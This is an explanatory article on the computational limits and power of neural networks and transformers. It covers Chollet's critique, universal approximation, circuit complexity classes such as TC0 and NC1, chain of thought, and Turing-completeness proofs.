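# What neural networks can and cannot represent as algorithms and programs

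## The claim that most programs cannot be neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Most of today's artificial intelligence, from image recognition to the language models behind chatbots, consists of such functions. A computer program is a list of explicit instructions, usually written by a person. Both turn inputs into outputs, and people have long asked how much of what programs do a network could also do, such as sorting a list, planning a route or writing software. Mathematicians have proved partial answers, other researchers have run experiments on small networks, and large models now have a record in real work. The answers often seem to contradict each other, and much of the contradiction comes from using "can" in different senses.

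In May 2017, François Chollet, who worked at Google, published a well-known post, *The limitations of deep learning*, on the blog of Keras, a software library he had created for building neural networks. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. Chollet wrote that "most programs cannot be expressed as deep learning models" and named several things such models would remain unable to do. His argument starts from how a network computes.

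### How a network computes and learns

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds, and hands a new list to the next layer. Chollet and Watson, in *Deep Learning with Python* (third edition, 2025), write a standard layer as

output = relu(W · input + b)

where relu(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. W and b are the weights, the numbers that fix what the network computes. Take the smallest possible layer, with one input, W = 2 and b = −4. An input of 5 gives 6. An input of 1 gives −2, which relu turns into 0.

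Without the relu step, depth would be pointless. Two layers in a row would compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), a single layer with different weights.

A forward pass runs an input through all the layers of a network, for example turning pixel values into the output "cat, 0.9". Training starts with random weights and repeats a short loop. The training software runs a forward pass on some examples with known answers, computes a loss that measures how far off the outputs are, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Deep Learning with Python* gives an example with a single weight. The loss is 0.5 when the weight is 0.3, 0.6 when it is 0.35, and 0.4 when it is 0.25, so the weight should go down. Testing every weight this way would be impractical in a network with billions of them, so gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss for all the weights at once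 and moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

This only works if a small change in a weight makes a small, predictable change in the loss. Every operation in the network therefore has to be continuous, and smooth nearly everywhere.

### Chollet's argument

An input made of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and each layer of a network moves such points. Chollet compares the data to a crumpled ball of paper. Each layer is like one simple movement of the fingers, and the whole network is the series of movements that flattens the sheet. On this view, a trained network is one very complicated continuous transformation from one space to another.

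The Keras essay concludes from this that the training examples have to cover the input space densely, because training fits the transformation to them. The network can interpolate near those examples, but its outputs soon stop making sense farther away. Chollet called this local generalization and contrasted it with the "extreme generalization" of people, who can handle situations they have never faced before. In his example, a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn which launch parameters land a rocket on the moon, whereas people worked out the physics and can do it in one or a few attempts.

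Many programs fit this picture badly because they work in discrete steps. For example, carrying in addition means that changing one digit of the input can change every digit of the output: 4999 + 5000 is 9999, but 4999 + 5001 is 10000.

Still, continuity alone rules out less than it seems to. Take the rule "output 1 if exactly one of the two bits a and b is 1". The formula relu(a + b) − 2·relu(a + b − 1) follows it exactly, giving 0 for two zeros, 1 for a single one, and 2 − 2 = 0 for two ones. This formula is continuous, and it is also a tiny neural network. It gives fractional values for some fractional inputs, but the rule only takes bits. *Deep Learning with Python* acknowledges that one can embed discrete programs in a continuous surface, much as a polynomial can pass through any set of points if it has enough coefficients. The argument therefore has to rest on how large the network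 must be and how training could find it.

### What he said networks would not do

Chollet made his claims concrete enough to check.

- Software from a description. Suppose someone collected hundreds of thousands, even millions, of product descriptions written by product managers, each with the source code that engineers wrote to match. Chollet held that nobody could use them to train a model to read a description and generate the codebase.
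- Reasoning in general, for which his examples were programming and applying the scientific method.
- Long-term planning.
- Algorithmic manipulation of data. Here his example was sorting, and the wording is milder: even learning to sort is "tremendously difficult".

He thought the barrier would remain "no matter how much data you throw at them", and that adding more layers and data would only superficially relieve the problem.

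But he was writing about "current deep learning techniques", meaning a network that maps an input straight to an output. In the companion essay, *The future of deep learning*, he expected later systems to reason by combining networks with loops, search, memory and other parts of ordinary software. So if a machine one day turned descriptions into working code, we would have to know how it did so to judge his claim.

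### Four questions inside one sentence

The sentence about "most programs" comes with an explanation, which Chollet and Watson kept almost word for word in 2025. According to this explanation, for most tasks either no network of practical size does the job, or one exists but may not be learnable, because the transformation is too complex or the right data do not exist. These obstacles are different enough that evidence about one may have no bearing on another.

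The easiest question to answer, at least for a finite list of inputs, is whether a suitable network exists at all. Even Gary Marcus, who shared Chollet's doubt that deep learning could reach general intelligence on its own, accepted in *Deep Learning* (2018) that networks can in principle represent any finite mapping from inputs to outputs, given infinite data.

Programs are harder to represent with a network of practical size. A network could add by storing the answer to every possible sum. For two four-digit numbers, that takes 100 million entries, which is feasible. For two twenty-digit numbers, it takes 10⁴⁰, more than any computer could ever hold. A network that carries digits, as children learn to do, doesn't need to store these answers. So it matters which programs have a compact method that fits into a network's layers.

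Even a compact network is no use if training does not find it. Marcus described a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to output whatever number they were given, written in binary digits. A network can do this by connecting each input digit only to the matching output digit. Marcus trained the networks only on even numbers. They got those right, along with some even numbers they had not seen, but failed on all the odd ones, giving 14 for 15, for example. The last digit had been 0 in every training example, so always outputting 0 there produced no error for gradient descent to correct. Adding more units or layers did not help. The networks were small and simple even by the standards of 2018, but the experiment separates whether training finds a solution from whether one exists and how large it must be, since a small solution did exist. Whether to blame the training method or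 the missing odd numbers is partly a matter of judgment, though people do generalize from such examples.

Chollet's sentence leaves out a fourth question, which is whether the network does the work alone or as part of a larger system. His companion essay comes close to this question in discussing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. He judged that most of AlphaGo's intelligence lay in a search procedure that programmers had written by hand, with learning confined to a few submodules. A few months later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Software 2.0* (2017), described its successor, AlphaGo Zero, as a network that takes in the raw board and plays a move, although AlphaGo Zero also searched ahead through possible moves. Whether such a program is evidence about neural networks depends on what one counts as part of the network, which is harder to decide for language models.

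### Language models, and what surrounds them

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate list of numbers for each position in the text. Attention moves information between positions by giving each position a weighted average of what other positions hold.

*Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates attention with the words "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". Here "it" could still mean the chicken or the road, so the numbers for "it" should draw mostly on those two words. In a made-up example, "chicken" gets a share of 0.5, "road" 0.4 and "because" 0.1, and those positions hold the values 10, 20 and 0, so the result is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 13. Each share comes from comparing the list of numbers at "it" with the list at the other position. A closer match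 gives a larger share, and the network's weights determine what counts as a match. In a model that writes text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

One forward pass produces only probabilities for the next token. After "So long and thanks for", for example, a likely next token is "all". To generate a whole answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text, runs the network on the longer text, and repeats.

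That is a loop, and the network did not learn it. *The future of deep learning* makes the same observation about recurrent networks, an older design that applies the same transformation repeatedly, in a "for loop" that programmers wrote. Chollet thought the loop added only a little power, since each step was still a smooth transformation and the network carried its memory forward as a point in a continuous space. A text-generating transformer carries memory forward differently, because each step adds a discrete symbol to the text that later steps can use unchanged.

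In chain of thought, the model writes intermediate text before its answer. For 47 × 36, it might write that 47 × 30 is 1410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add the two to get 1692, so the last step doesn't have to contain the whole multiplication. Karpathy points out in his essay that a typical forward pass takes the same amount of arithmetic every time, while an ordinary program can loop until it has finished. Writing more steps gives the model more passes, and therefore more computation.

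The context window, the largest amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how far this goes. If the window holds 1,000 tokens and the task is to add 1,500 numbers, the first and last numbers never appear in it together, so something has to keep a running total.

Often the harness, the software around a model that manages its context, memory and tools, does the computation instead of the network. A model asked for 4357 + 8936 may write a line of Python code. The harness runs the code and inserts the result, 13293, into the text, and the model copies it into its answer. The system as a whole has added correctly, but the network only picked a suitable tool, which is a different skill from carrying digits.

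### Functions and algorithms

Even for a network on its own, correct answers don't show which algorithm it uses. A function specifies which output goes with each input, while an algorithm is a series of steps that produces the output, and many algorithms can compute the same function. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives a very simple example in which a network learns to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. The network might double the input and then add two (2x + 2), add one and then double (2(x + 1)), or recall four memorized answers.

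According to the usual proposal, one of these descriptions is true of the network when the network's parts match the description's steps. If the network computes 2(x + 1), for example, it should contain a quantity that corresponds to x + 1. Morrison, a philosopher, objects that researchers have found such parts in only a handful of cases. Another option is to judge by behaviour alone, including behaviour on new inputs. This can expose memorization, since a stored table has no entry for a new input such as 5, but it cannot distinguish 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1), because the two always give the same output. Some philosophers and neuroscientists conclude that networks do not implement algorithms at all.

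Morrison suggests inferring a network's algorithm from what the network learns quickly afterwards. Turning 2(x + 1) into 4(x + 1) requires changing one number, while turning 2x + 2 into the equivalent 4x + 4 requires changing two. He trained two small networks of the same design on 2x + 2, from different random starting weights, and then retrained both on related functions. One was quicker to learn 4x + 4 and similar functions, and the other was quicker to learn 4x + 2 and similar functions. He infers that the first may compute 2(x + 1) and the second 2x + 2, although both had learned the same function. The experiment shows that networks with matching outputs can differ in how they learn later, but two tiny networks do not establish a theory. The proposal also has the odd consequence that a network's algorithm depends partly on how one would go on to train it.

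The distinction is crucial to Chollet's claim because a program usually covers inputs of any size. A few lines of Python can sort a list of five numbers or five million. A network that sorts every list of five has learned the function for lists of five, but that alone is no reason to expect it to sort a list of ten.

Karpathy took the opposite view of what training does. *Software 2.0* describes the weights as code in a language that people can hardly write, and gradient descent as a search through possible programs for one that fits the examples. Others have since gone further, proposing that this search tends to find compact algorithms rather than stored answers. In 2017 both Karpathy and Chollet regarded networks as learnable programs limited to a subset of all programs. Karpathy described that subset as continuous, while Chollet called it "very narrow and specific". They disagreed about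 how much of what people want from software the subset includes.

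## Proofs about what one pass through a network can compute

The best-known theorem about neural networks seems to contradict Chollet outright. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single layer between input and output can come as close as one likes to any continuous function. This is the universal approximation theorem. More exactly, take a continuous function f whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, and choose a tolerance, say 0.01. Then there are a number N and a set of weights for which

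g(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

differs from f(x) by less than 0.01 at every such x. Here σ is a fixed curve that rises from 0 to 1, and later proofs cover relu as well.

The theorem only concerns how close a network can get on a bounded region, though people sometimes read much more into it. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes ChatGPT as "the definitive proof of that potential". The function x² illustrates what can happen outside the region. Ten relu units can trace x² between 0 and 1 with ten straight segments, with an error of at most 0.0025. Beyond 1 the network continues along its last segment, so at x = 10 it outputs 18.1 instead of 100. More units would reduce the error inside the region, but far enough out a relu network always follows a straight line, so its error on x² keeps growing.

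The theorem also puts no limit on N. An obvious way to build g is to divide the region into small cells and fit each one, but 100 inputs with ten divisions each produce 10¹⁰⁰ cells. Even when good weights exist, training may not find them, as Marcus's digit-copying networks showed.

### Sharp rules from continuous parts

The relu formula for "exactly one of two bits" already showed that a continuous network can follow a discrete rule. More generally, two relu units are enough to make a switch:

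stepₖ(s) = relu(s − k + 1) − relu(s − k)

For whole numbers s, this gives 1 if s is at least k and 0 otherwise. Between k − 1 and k, it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Larger weights can make this ramp arbitrarily steep. A computer stores every input with a limited number of bits, so there is always a gap between neighbouring values, and a steep enough ramp fits inside it.

A threshold unit stepₖ(s) outputs 1 if s is at least k, and 0 otherwise. Three of these units can compute the parity of three bits a, b and c, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. Let s = a + b + c. The parity is then step₁(s) − step₂(s) + step₃(s).

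| s (number of ones) | step₁ | step₂ | step₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Parity is as sensitive to its input as a function of bits can be, since changing any one bit always changes the answer. The same construction still computes the parity of n bits with n threshold units.

Another construction works for any table. The unit relu(a − b + c − 1) gives 1 for the input 1, 0, 1 and gives 0 for the other seven inputs. Summing one such unit for each row whose output should be 1 reproduces the whole table. For the parity of 20 bits, this would take 524,288 units instead of 20. A continuous network can therefore follow any rule on a fixed number of bits exactly, but the number of units needed varies enormously from rule to rule.

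### What "most" can mean

In 1949, Claude Shannon worked out how large a circuit usually has to be to compute a function. A circuit is a fixed wiring of simple logic gates that takes inputs of one length.

A function from n bits to one bit is defined by a table with 2ⁿ rows, and each row's output can be 0 or 1, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such functions. For 20 bits, that means 2^1,048,576 functions. A circuit with 10,000 two-input gates can be described by listing, for each gate, which of the 16 possible operations it performs and which two earlier gates or inputs feed it. That takes about 31 bits per gate, or 310,000 bits for the circuit, so there are at most about 2^310,000 such circuits. They can therefore compute fewer than one in 2^700,000 of the functions of 20 bits. In general, most functions of n bits need roughly 2ⁿ/n gates.

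In this sense, most functions have no neural network of practical size, but the argument is not specific to networks. A 39-kilobyte file also holds about 310,000 bits, so hardly any functions of 20 bits have a Python program that short. Most functions are tables without any pattern, so they have no compact form of any kind.

Chollet's sentence was about programs, however, and a function that someone has programmed is already one of the rare exceptions. If a program takes inputs of a fixed length and finishes within T steps, you can turn it into a circuit by laying out a copy of the computer's memory for every step and wiring each copy to the next. The simplest version takes about T² gates, because there are T copies and each can have up to T memory cells. But the computer changes only a little of its memory at each step. In 1979 Nicholas Pippenger and Michael Fischer used this to reduce the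 number of gates to about T log T for programs on a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with a finite rule table and an unlimited tape. For a million steps, that is about 20 million gates, times some constant, instead of a trillion.

Each gate then becomes a small part of the network. For bits a and b, NOT a is 1 − a, a AND b is relu(a + b − 1), and a OR b is a + b − relu(a + b − 1). The resulting network is about as large as the circuit.

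This is a strong reason to doubt the claim that most programs have no network of practical size. If a program runs in reasonable time on inputs of a given length, a network of comparable size can do the same job. However, each input length may need its own network, whereas the program handles all of them. The network may also need to be very deep. If every step of the program depends on the one before, the network may need one or several layers for each step, so a program with a million steps might need around a million layers. Language models have far fewer. Meta's Llama 3.1 family, for example, includes a model with 32 layers and one with 80. The important question is therefore which programs can run in a small, fixed number of layers.

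### Circuits of fixed depth

Complexity theorists had studied this question about circuits for decades before transformers existed. They sort problems into classes by how a circuit's depth, the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, must grow with the input length n. In all the classes below, the circuits have polynomial size, meaning the number of gates may grow like n² or n³ but not like 2ⁿ.

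| Class | Depth | Gates | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Fixed | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | Fixed | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1 | Parity, sorting, multiplication |
| NC1 | Proportional to log n | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | Evaluating a logical formula |

Everything in AC0 is also in TC0, and everything in TC0 is also in NC1.

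A circuit of fixed depth can add two numbers, even though a carry can travel from the last digit all the way to the first, because it can work out all the carries at once. A digit position receives a carry exactly when some position to its right has digits that sum to at least 10 and every position in between has digits that sum to at least 9. In 4999 + 5001, the last digits sum to 10 and the next two pairs sum to 9, so a carry reaches the thousands. In 4999 + 5000, no pair sums to 10, so there are no carries. The circuit can check all these conditions in parallel with AND and OR gates.

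Sorting, Chollet's example of algorithmic data manipulation, works in a similar way. In the list 7, 2, 5, the 7 goes third because two numbers are smaller. A circuit can do this count for every item at once, breaking ties by original position, but counting requires majority gates. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) lists sorting, multiplication, division and parity among the problems that are in TC0 but not in AC0. The construction with thresholds puts parity in TC0, and no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute it without majority gates.

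### Why a transformer's forward pass stays within TC0

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions in the text at the same time, much like a circuit of fixed depth. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer with log precision can be converted, piece by piece, into such a circuit. Log precision means that everything the transformer stores at one position in a text of n positions fits into c · log n bits, for some constant c. That is enough to point to any position, since 20 bits can number a million positions, but not enough to copy the whole text into one position.

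1. Any function of c · log n bits has a table with only 2 to the power c · log n rows, which equals nᶜ. For a text of 1,000 tokens and c = 2, that is a million rows. A circuit can store the table with one AND gate per row, followed by OR gates that collect the results, and this takes a depth of 3 however complicated the function is.
2. Attention compares each position with every other. Each comparison is a function of two short lists of bits, so it has a table of this kind, and the circuit carries out all n² comparisons in parallel.
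3. Attention then takes a weighted average, for which the circuit has to add up n numbers. This is where it needs majority gates. With them, a fixed depth is enough.
4. Whatever else the layer does at a position, such as multiplying by weights and applying relu, is again a function of a few short lists of bits, so another table takes care of it.
5. The circuit repeats this for each layer. If adding n numbers takes depth a, then a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d.

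The length of the text, n, does not appear in that last formula. Longer texts make the circuit wider but not deeper, so the whole transformer is in TC0.

Because each input length has its own circuit, a family of circuits can give answers that no program could compute, simply by having the right answer built in for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal ruled this out for transformers by showing that a simple program with very little memory can write out the circuit for any input length n. Their paper *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) set a stricter requirement, that the program compute any detail of the circuit's wiring in time proportional to log n.

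*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) showed that transformers stay in TC0 even with much more precise numbers. The number of bits can grow like n² or n¹⁰, because circuits of fixed depth can also add, multiply and divide numbers of that length. The paper also covered average-hard attention, a simplified kind of attention in which each position attends equally to the positions that match it best and ignores the rest. Transformers with this kind of attention stay in TC0 with no rounding at all, at least if they don't use layer normalization, a step that rescales the numbers.

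Reducing the precision to a constant number of bits limits what a transformer can compute. As the text grows, an even average over n positions eventually gives each position a share so small that it rounds to zero. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) summarizes results that place such transformers in AC0. According to *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023), they cannot even recognize, at every length, whether a text consists of some zeros followed by equally many ones. Real models do use a constant number of bits, usually 16 or 32 per number, but this kind of failure only has to appear in texts long enough for the rounding to matter, so theorists usually assume log precision.

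### What does fit into one pass

Transformers can reach this ceiling if they have enough room. Attention between n positions makes about n² comparisons, while a TC0 circuit may need n³ gates or more. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that every problem in TC0 can be solved by a transformer whose list of numbers at each position grows with the length of the text.

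Padding the input with meaningless tokens, such as dots, also gives the network more positions to work in. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) proves that padded transformers with average-hard attention can solve exactly the problems in TC0. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that the same result holds for ordinary attention, and for both narrow and wide networks, as long as precision grows at least like log n. With constant precision, padded transformers can solve exactly the problems in AC0.

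So transformers can in principle sort, multiply and divide in a single pass. This doesn't refute Chollet, whose complaint was about learning to sort.

A transformer can compute parity even without padding. One attention step averages all the bits, which gives the number of ones divided by n. Each position i carries the value i/n and a label for whether i is odd or even. A second attention step finds the position whose value matches the average and copies its label, which is the parity of the input. Strobl and colleagues cite a transformer of this kind that uses ordinary attention, although one is very hard to find by training.

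### Tracking permutations

A single pass through a network has trouble with tasks where many small steps have to happen in order. One example is tracking where five different objects end up when they are hidden under five cups and the cups are swapped repeatedly. A program can do this in a few lines by keeping the current arrangement in memory and updating it after each swap. There are only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 arrangements, and mathematicians call this system of rearrangements S₅.

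Counting the swaps doesn't help here, because their order matters. Suppose a ball is under cup 1. Swapping cups 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, moves the ball to position 3. Making the same swaps in the opposite order moves it to position 2. With three or four cups, mathematicians can still break the problem down into a few rounds of counting, but no such breakdown exists for five or more.

In 1989 David Barrington proved that tracking five cups is as hard as anything in NC1. He showed how to rewrite any circuit as a sequence of shuffles of five cups, where each input bit decides which of two shuffles to perform. The cups all return to where they began exactly when the circuit outputs 0. A circuit of depth d turns into at most 4ᵈ shuffles, so a circuit of depth log₂ n needs at most n², which is polynomial in n. If TC0 circuits could track five cups, they could therefore compute everything in NC1,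 and the two classes would be the same.

Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 are different. If so, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision can track five cups over arbitrarily long sequences in one pass. The same goes for evaluating logical formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). A transformer can check that the parentheses match, as Chiang points out, but deciding whether the formula is true is as hard as any problem in NC1.

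However, nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. Theorists know little about what majority gates cannot do. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still described it as an open question whether TC0 contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. A proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would also settle that question. The "cannot" here therefore assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ, as is widely believed.

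Merrill and Sabharwal give a longer list of problems that are out of reach under similar assumptions. Some reveal little about neural networks in particular, because no known program solves them quickly in every case. These include general planning problems and deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. For one problem, computing the permanent of a matrix (a relative of the determinant in which every minus sign becomes a plus), the limit needs no unproved assumption, but no fast program is known for that either. The problems that an ordinary program solves easily reveal more about networks. They include checking whether roads connect two towns and whether rules of the form "if A and B, then C" contradict each other.

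"The Parallelism Tradeoff: Limitations of Log-Precision Transformers" speculates that these limits result from processing all positions in parallel, which is also why companies can train transformers on enormous amounts of text. Any other design that is equally parallel would probably have similar limits, which the paper calls the parallelism tradeoff. It also suggests that the restriction may instead help, by narrowing down what training has to search through.

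The theorem applies only to texts that are long enough, because for any given length, a sufficiently large network can store a table of the answers. It is also limited to a single pass, so it doesn't cover a transformer that writes down the arrangement of the cups after each swap and reads it back.

### Letting the depth grow slightly

For texts of limited length, it matters how quickly the required number of layers grows with length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that the number can grow very slowly.

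The method combines the swaps in pairs. With eight swaps, the first round computes the combined effect of swaps 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, which leaves four rearrangements. The second round combines these in pairs to get two, and the third combines those to get one. For 1,024 swaps it takes ten rounds, and for a million it takes twenty. A transformer can do every combination in a round at the same time, so the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of swaps. The same method works for any task that a program can do by reading the input once from start to finish with a fixed amount of memory.

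In the paper's construction, a transformer for inputs of length n needs 4 · log₂ n + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up. With 32 layers it can handle inputs up to length 64 (the paper gives 107, which ignores the rounding), and with 80 layers up to 262,144. Networks of these depths can definitely handle these lengths with suitable weights, and a better construction might handle longer ones. A network can also handle every length with one set of weights by repeating a block of eight layers log₂ n times and then applying nine final layers.

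Checking whether two points in a graph are connected has a similar solution. The transformer doubles the length of the paths it has checked in each round. It can do this because there is a path of up to eight steps from one point to another exactly when some point in the middle is within four steps of both. 32 layers are enough for 128 points, and 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion. At that scale the obstacle is the size of the input rather than depth, because the construction also needs n³ filler tokens for a graph of n points. That is about 2 million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion.

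Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether trained networks behave this way. They trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five objects. They used only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, which are as hard to track as the full set. For each network, they recorded the furthest position at which it was right at least 95% of the time, and they kept the best of several training runs. In one series, which varied the number of layers from 6 to 24, the networks needed about 4.8 extra layers each time the length doubled, close to the 4 in the construction. According to the fitted line, 6 layers are enough to track about 23 rearrangements, and 24 layers are enough for about 310.

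The other series kept 6 layers and widened the network from 128 numbers per position to 1,024. Each doubling of the width added only about 7 rearrangements, for a total of around 30 at the widest. This agrees with the theory, in which widening a transformer of fixed depth leaves it in TC0. The networks were small, only seven depths and four widths were tested, and keeping the best runs tends to make the results look better. Even so, proofs about what networks can represent don't usually predict what networks learn this closely.

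A depth of log n also has limits. Evaluating a circuit that is itself part of the input is easy if one goes through the gates in order, but there may be no way to save time by working on many gates at once. Svete and colleagues showed that repeating a block of layers (log n)² or (log n)³ times gives circuits of correspondingly greater depth. Most theorists believe that no fixed power of log n is enough for problems like this one, although that is also unproved. If they are right, a transformer needs a number of sequential steps much closer to the number the program takes, and it can only perform that many by running many times.

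## Proofs about networks that compute over many steps

A network that runs many times can take as many steps as a program does, but it has to carry its intermediate results from one pass to the next. A recurrent network carries them in a fixed-length list of numbers, while a transformer with chain of thought carries them in the text it writes. Whether such a network can run every program depends on how much the numbers or the text can hold.

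Theorists compare these systems with the Turing machine, which can run any program that an ordinary computer can. The machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that sits on one cell at a time. At each step, it looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a finite table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A type of system is Turing-complete if, for every Turing machine, one system of that type gives the same answers on inputs of every length.

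### A whole tape inside one number

In the early 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks are Turing-complete. Their networks have a fixed number of units, so the construction stores the Turing machine's tape in the digits of the numbers the units hold. It splits the tape at the head into two stacks. To move the head one cell, the network takes the top symbol off one stack and puts it on the other.

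The network stores each stack as a fraction in base 4, where the digit 1 stands for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The stack 1, 0, 1, 1, with its top on the left, becomes 0.3133 in base 4, which is 223/256 or about 0.871. Call this number q, and let σ(x) = relu(x) − relu(x − 1), which limits x to the range from 0 to 1. The network then needs only three formulas.

- Reading the top bit: σ(4q − 2). Here 4q − 2 is about 1.48, so the result is 1.
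- Removing the top bit t: 4q − 2t − 1. This gives about 0.484, which is 0.133 in base 4, the same stack without its top.
- Adding a bit b: (q + 2b + 1)/4.

Encoding a stack with only the base-4 digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the possible values. A stack with 0 on top has a value between 0.25 and 0.5, and a stack with 1 on top has a value between 0.75 and 1, so a continuous function can separate them exactly. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a single point in a continuous space can hold an entire tape, although Chollet later thought that a recurrent loop added little power. One of Siegelmann and Sontag's networks, with 886 units, can run any program given to it as input.

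However, every symbol on a stack takes two bits. A standard 32-bit number has 24 bits for its digits, which is enough for about twelve symbols, and rounding destroys anything deeper in the stack. The precision therefore has to grow in proportion to the tape the program uses, as Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. A recurrent network that stores 1,000 numbers of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible states, and this number doesn't grow with the length of the input.

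### Keeping the tape in the text

A transformer can avoid this problem because its text gets longer as it works. For each step of the Turing machine, it writes one token that records the new state, the symbol written and the head's move. It never writes out the tape itself. To find the symbol under the head, it reconstructs the relevant cell in three stages, which Kolaitis and Sengupta outline:

1. Add up all the head's moves so far to get its current position.
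2. Find the most recent step at which the head was in this position.
3. Read the symbol that the machine wrote at that step. If the head has never been there, read the input instead.

A machine can add one to the binary number 1011 (11 in decimal) by starting on the leftmost digit and moving right until it reaches a blank cell. It then moves left, turning each 1 into a 0, until it finds a 0, which it turns into a 1.

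| Step | Cell | Last visit to this cell | Reads | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 1 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | 2 | None | 0 | 0 | Right |
| 3 | 3 | None | 1 | 1 | Right |
| 4 | 4 | None | 1 | 1 | Right |
| 5 | 5 | None | Blank | Blank | Left |
| 6 | 4 | Step 4 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| 7 | 3 | Step 3 | 1 | 0 | Left |
| 8 | 2 | Step 2 | 0 | 1 | Stops |

Before step 7, the head has moved right four times and left twice, so it is on cell 3, two cells to the right of its starting point. It was last there at step 3, when the machine wrote a 1. The latest token shows that the machine is carrying, so it changes the 1 to a 0. At the end, the last symbols written in the cells are 1100, which is 12 in binary.

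Attention computes averages, so it gives the tape head's average move instead of its position. If a move right counts as +1 and a move left as −1, the average is 2/2 before step 3 and 2/6 before step 7. The head is on the same cell both times, but the averages differ because the number of moves does. In their 2024 proof, Merrill and Sabharwal solved this by also storing 1 divided by the number of moves and using layer normalization to rescale the pair to a standard length. The pairs (2/2, 1/2) and (2/6, 1/6) are both multiples of (2, 1), so rescaling makes them identical, and attention can match them.

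This matching has to be very exact. For two cells 1,000 and 1,001 places from the start, the match is only about 5 parts in 10 trillion worse than a perfect one, so ordinary attention would give both cells nearly the same weight. The proof therefore assumes average-hard attention, which gives weight only to the best match.

A universal Turing machine runs any program written on its tape. A single set of weights can therefore, in principle, run any program supplied as text, and researchers have since written working interpreters into weights.

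### How much each amount of text buys

Kolaitis and Sengupta collect what several groups have proved about chains of thought of different lengths. Here n is the length of the input, and constant factors don't matter.

| Tokens written | Attention | Precision | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| log n | Ordinary | Constant | Nothing outside AC0 |
| log n | Ordinary | log n bits | Nothing outside TC0 |
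| n | Average-hard | log n bits | Everything that takes n steps, and nothing that needs more than n² |
| Polynomial in n | Average-hard | log n bits | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| No limit | Average-hard | Unlimited | Everything a Turing machine can |
| No limit | Ordinary | Logarithmic in the length of the whole text | Everything a Turing machine can |

A logarithmic number of tokens adds no computational power because there are so few possible chains. If each token is a 0 or a 1, ten tokens can form 1,024 chains, and log₂ n tokens can form n. A circuit can check every chain in parallel and keep the one in which each token matches what the transformer would have written.

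With about n tokens, a transformer can track the five cups at every length by writing down the arrangement after each swap.

A transformer can run a polynomial-time program by writing about one token per step, so it needs only polynomially many tokens. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run all the passes of a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens in polynomial time, so the transformer cannot solve anything harder than polynomial-time problems. Most of the limits from circuit theory therefore disappear if the model may write enough tokens, although a program with a million steps takes about a million of them.

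### Ordinary attention and small numbers

*Softmax Transformers Are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved that softmax attention, the kind real models use, is enough for a transformer to compute everything a Turing machine can. This had been an open question. The transformers in the proof simulate a counter machine instead of a Turing machine. A counter machine has a few counters and can only raise them, lower them and check whether they are zero, but Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such machines can also compute everything a Turing machine can. Attention is suited to counting because a counter is at zero exactly when the text contains as many tokens that raise it as tokens that lower it, and attention can compare these two amounts without singling out any one token.

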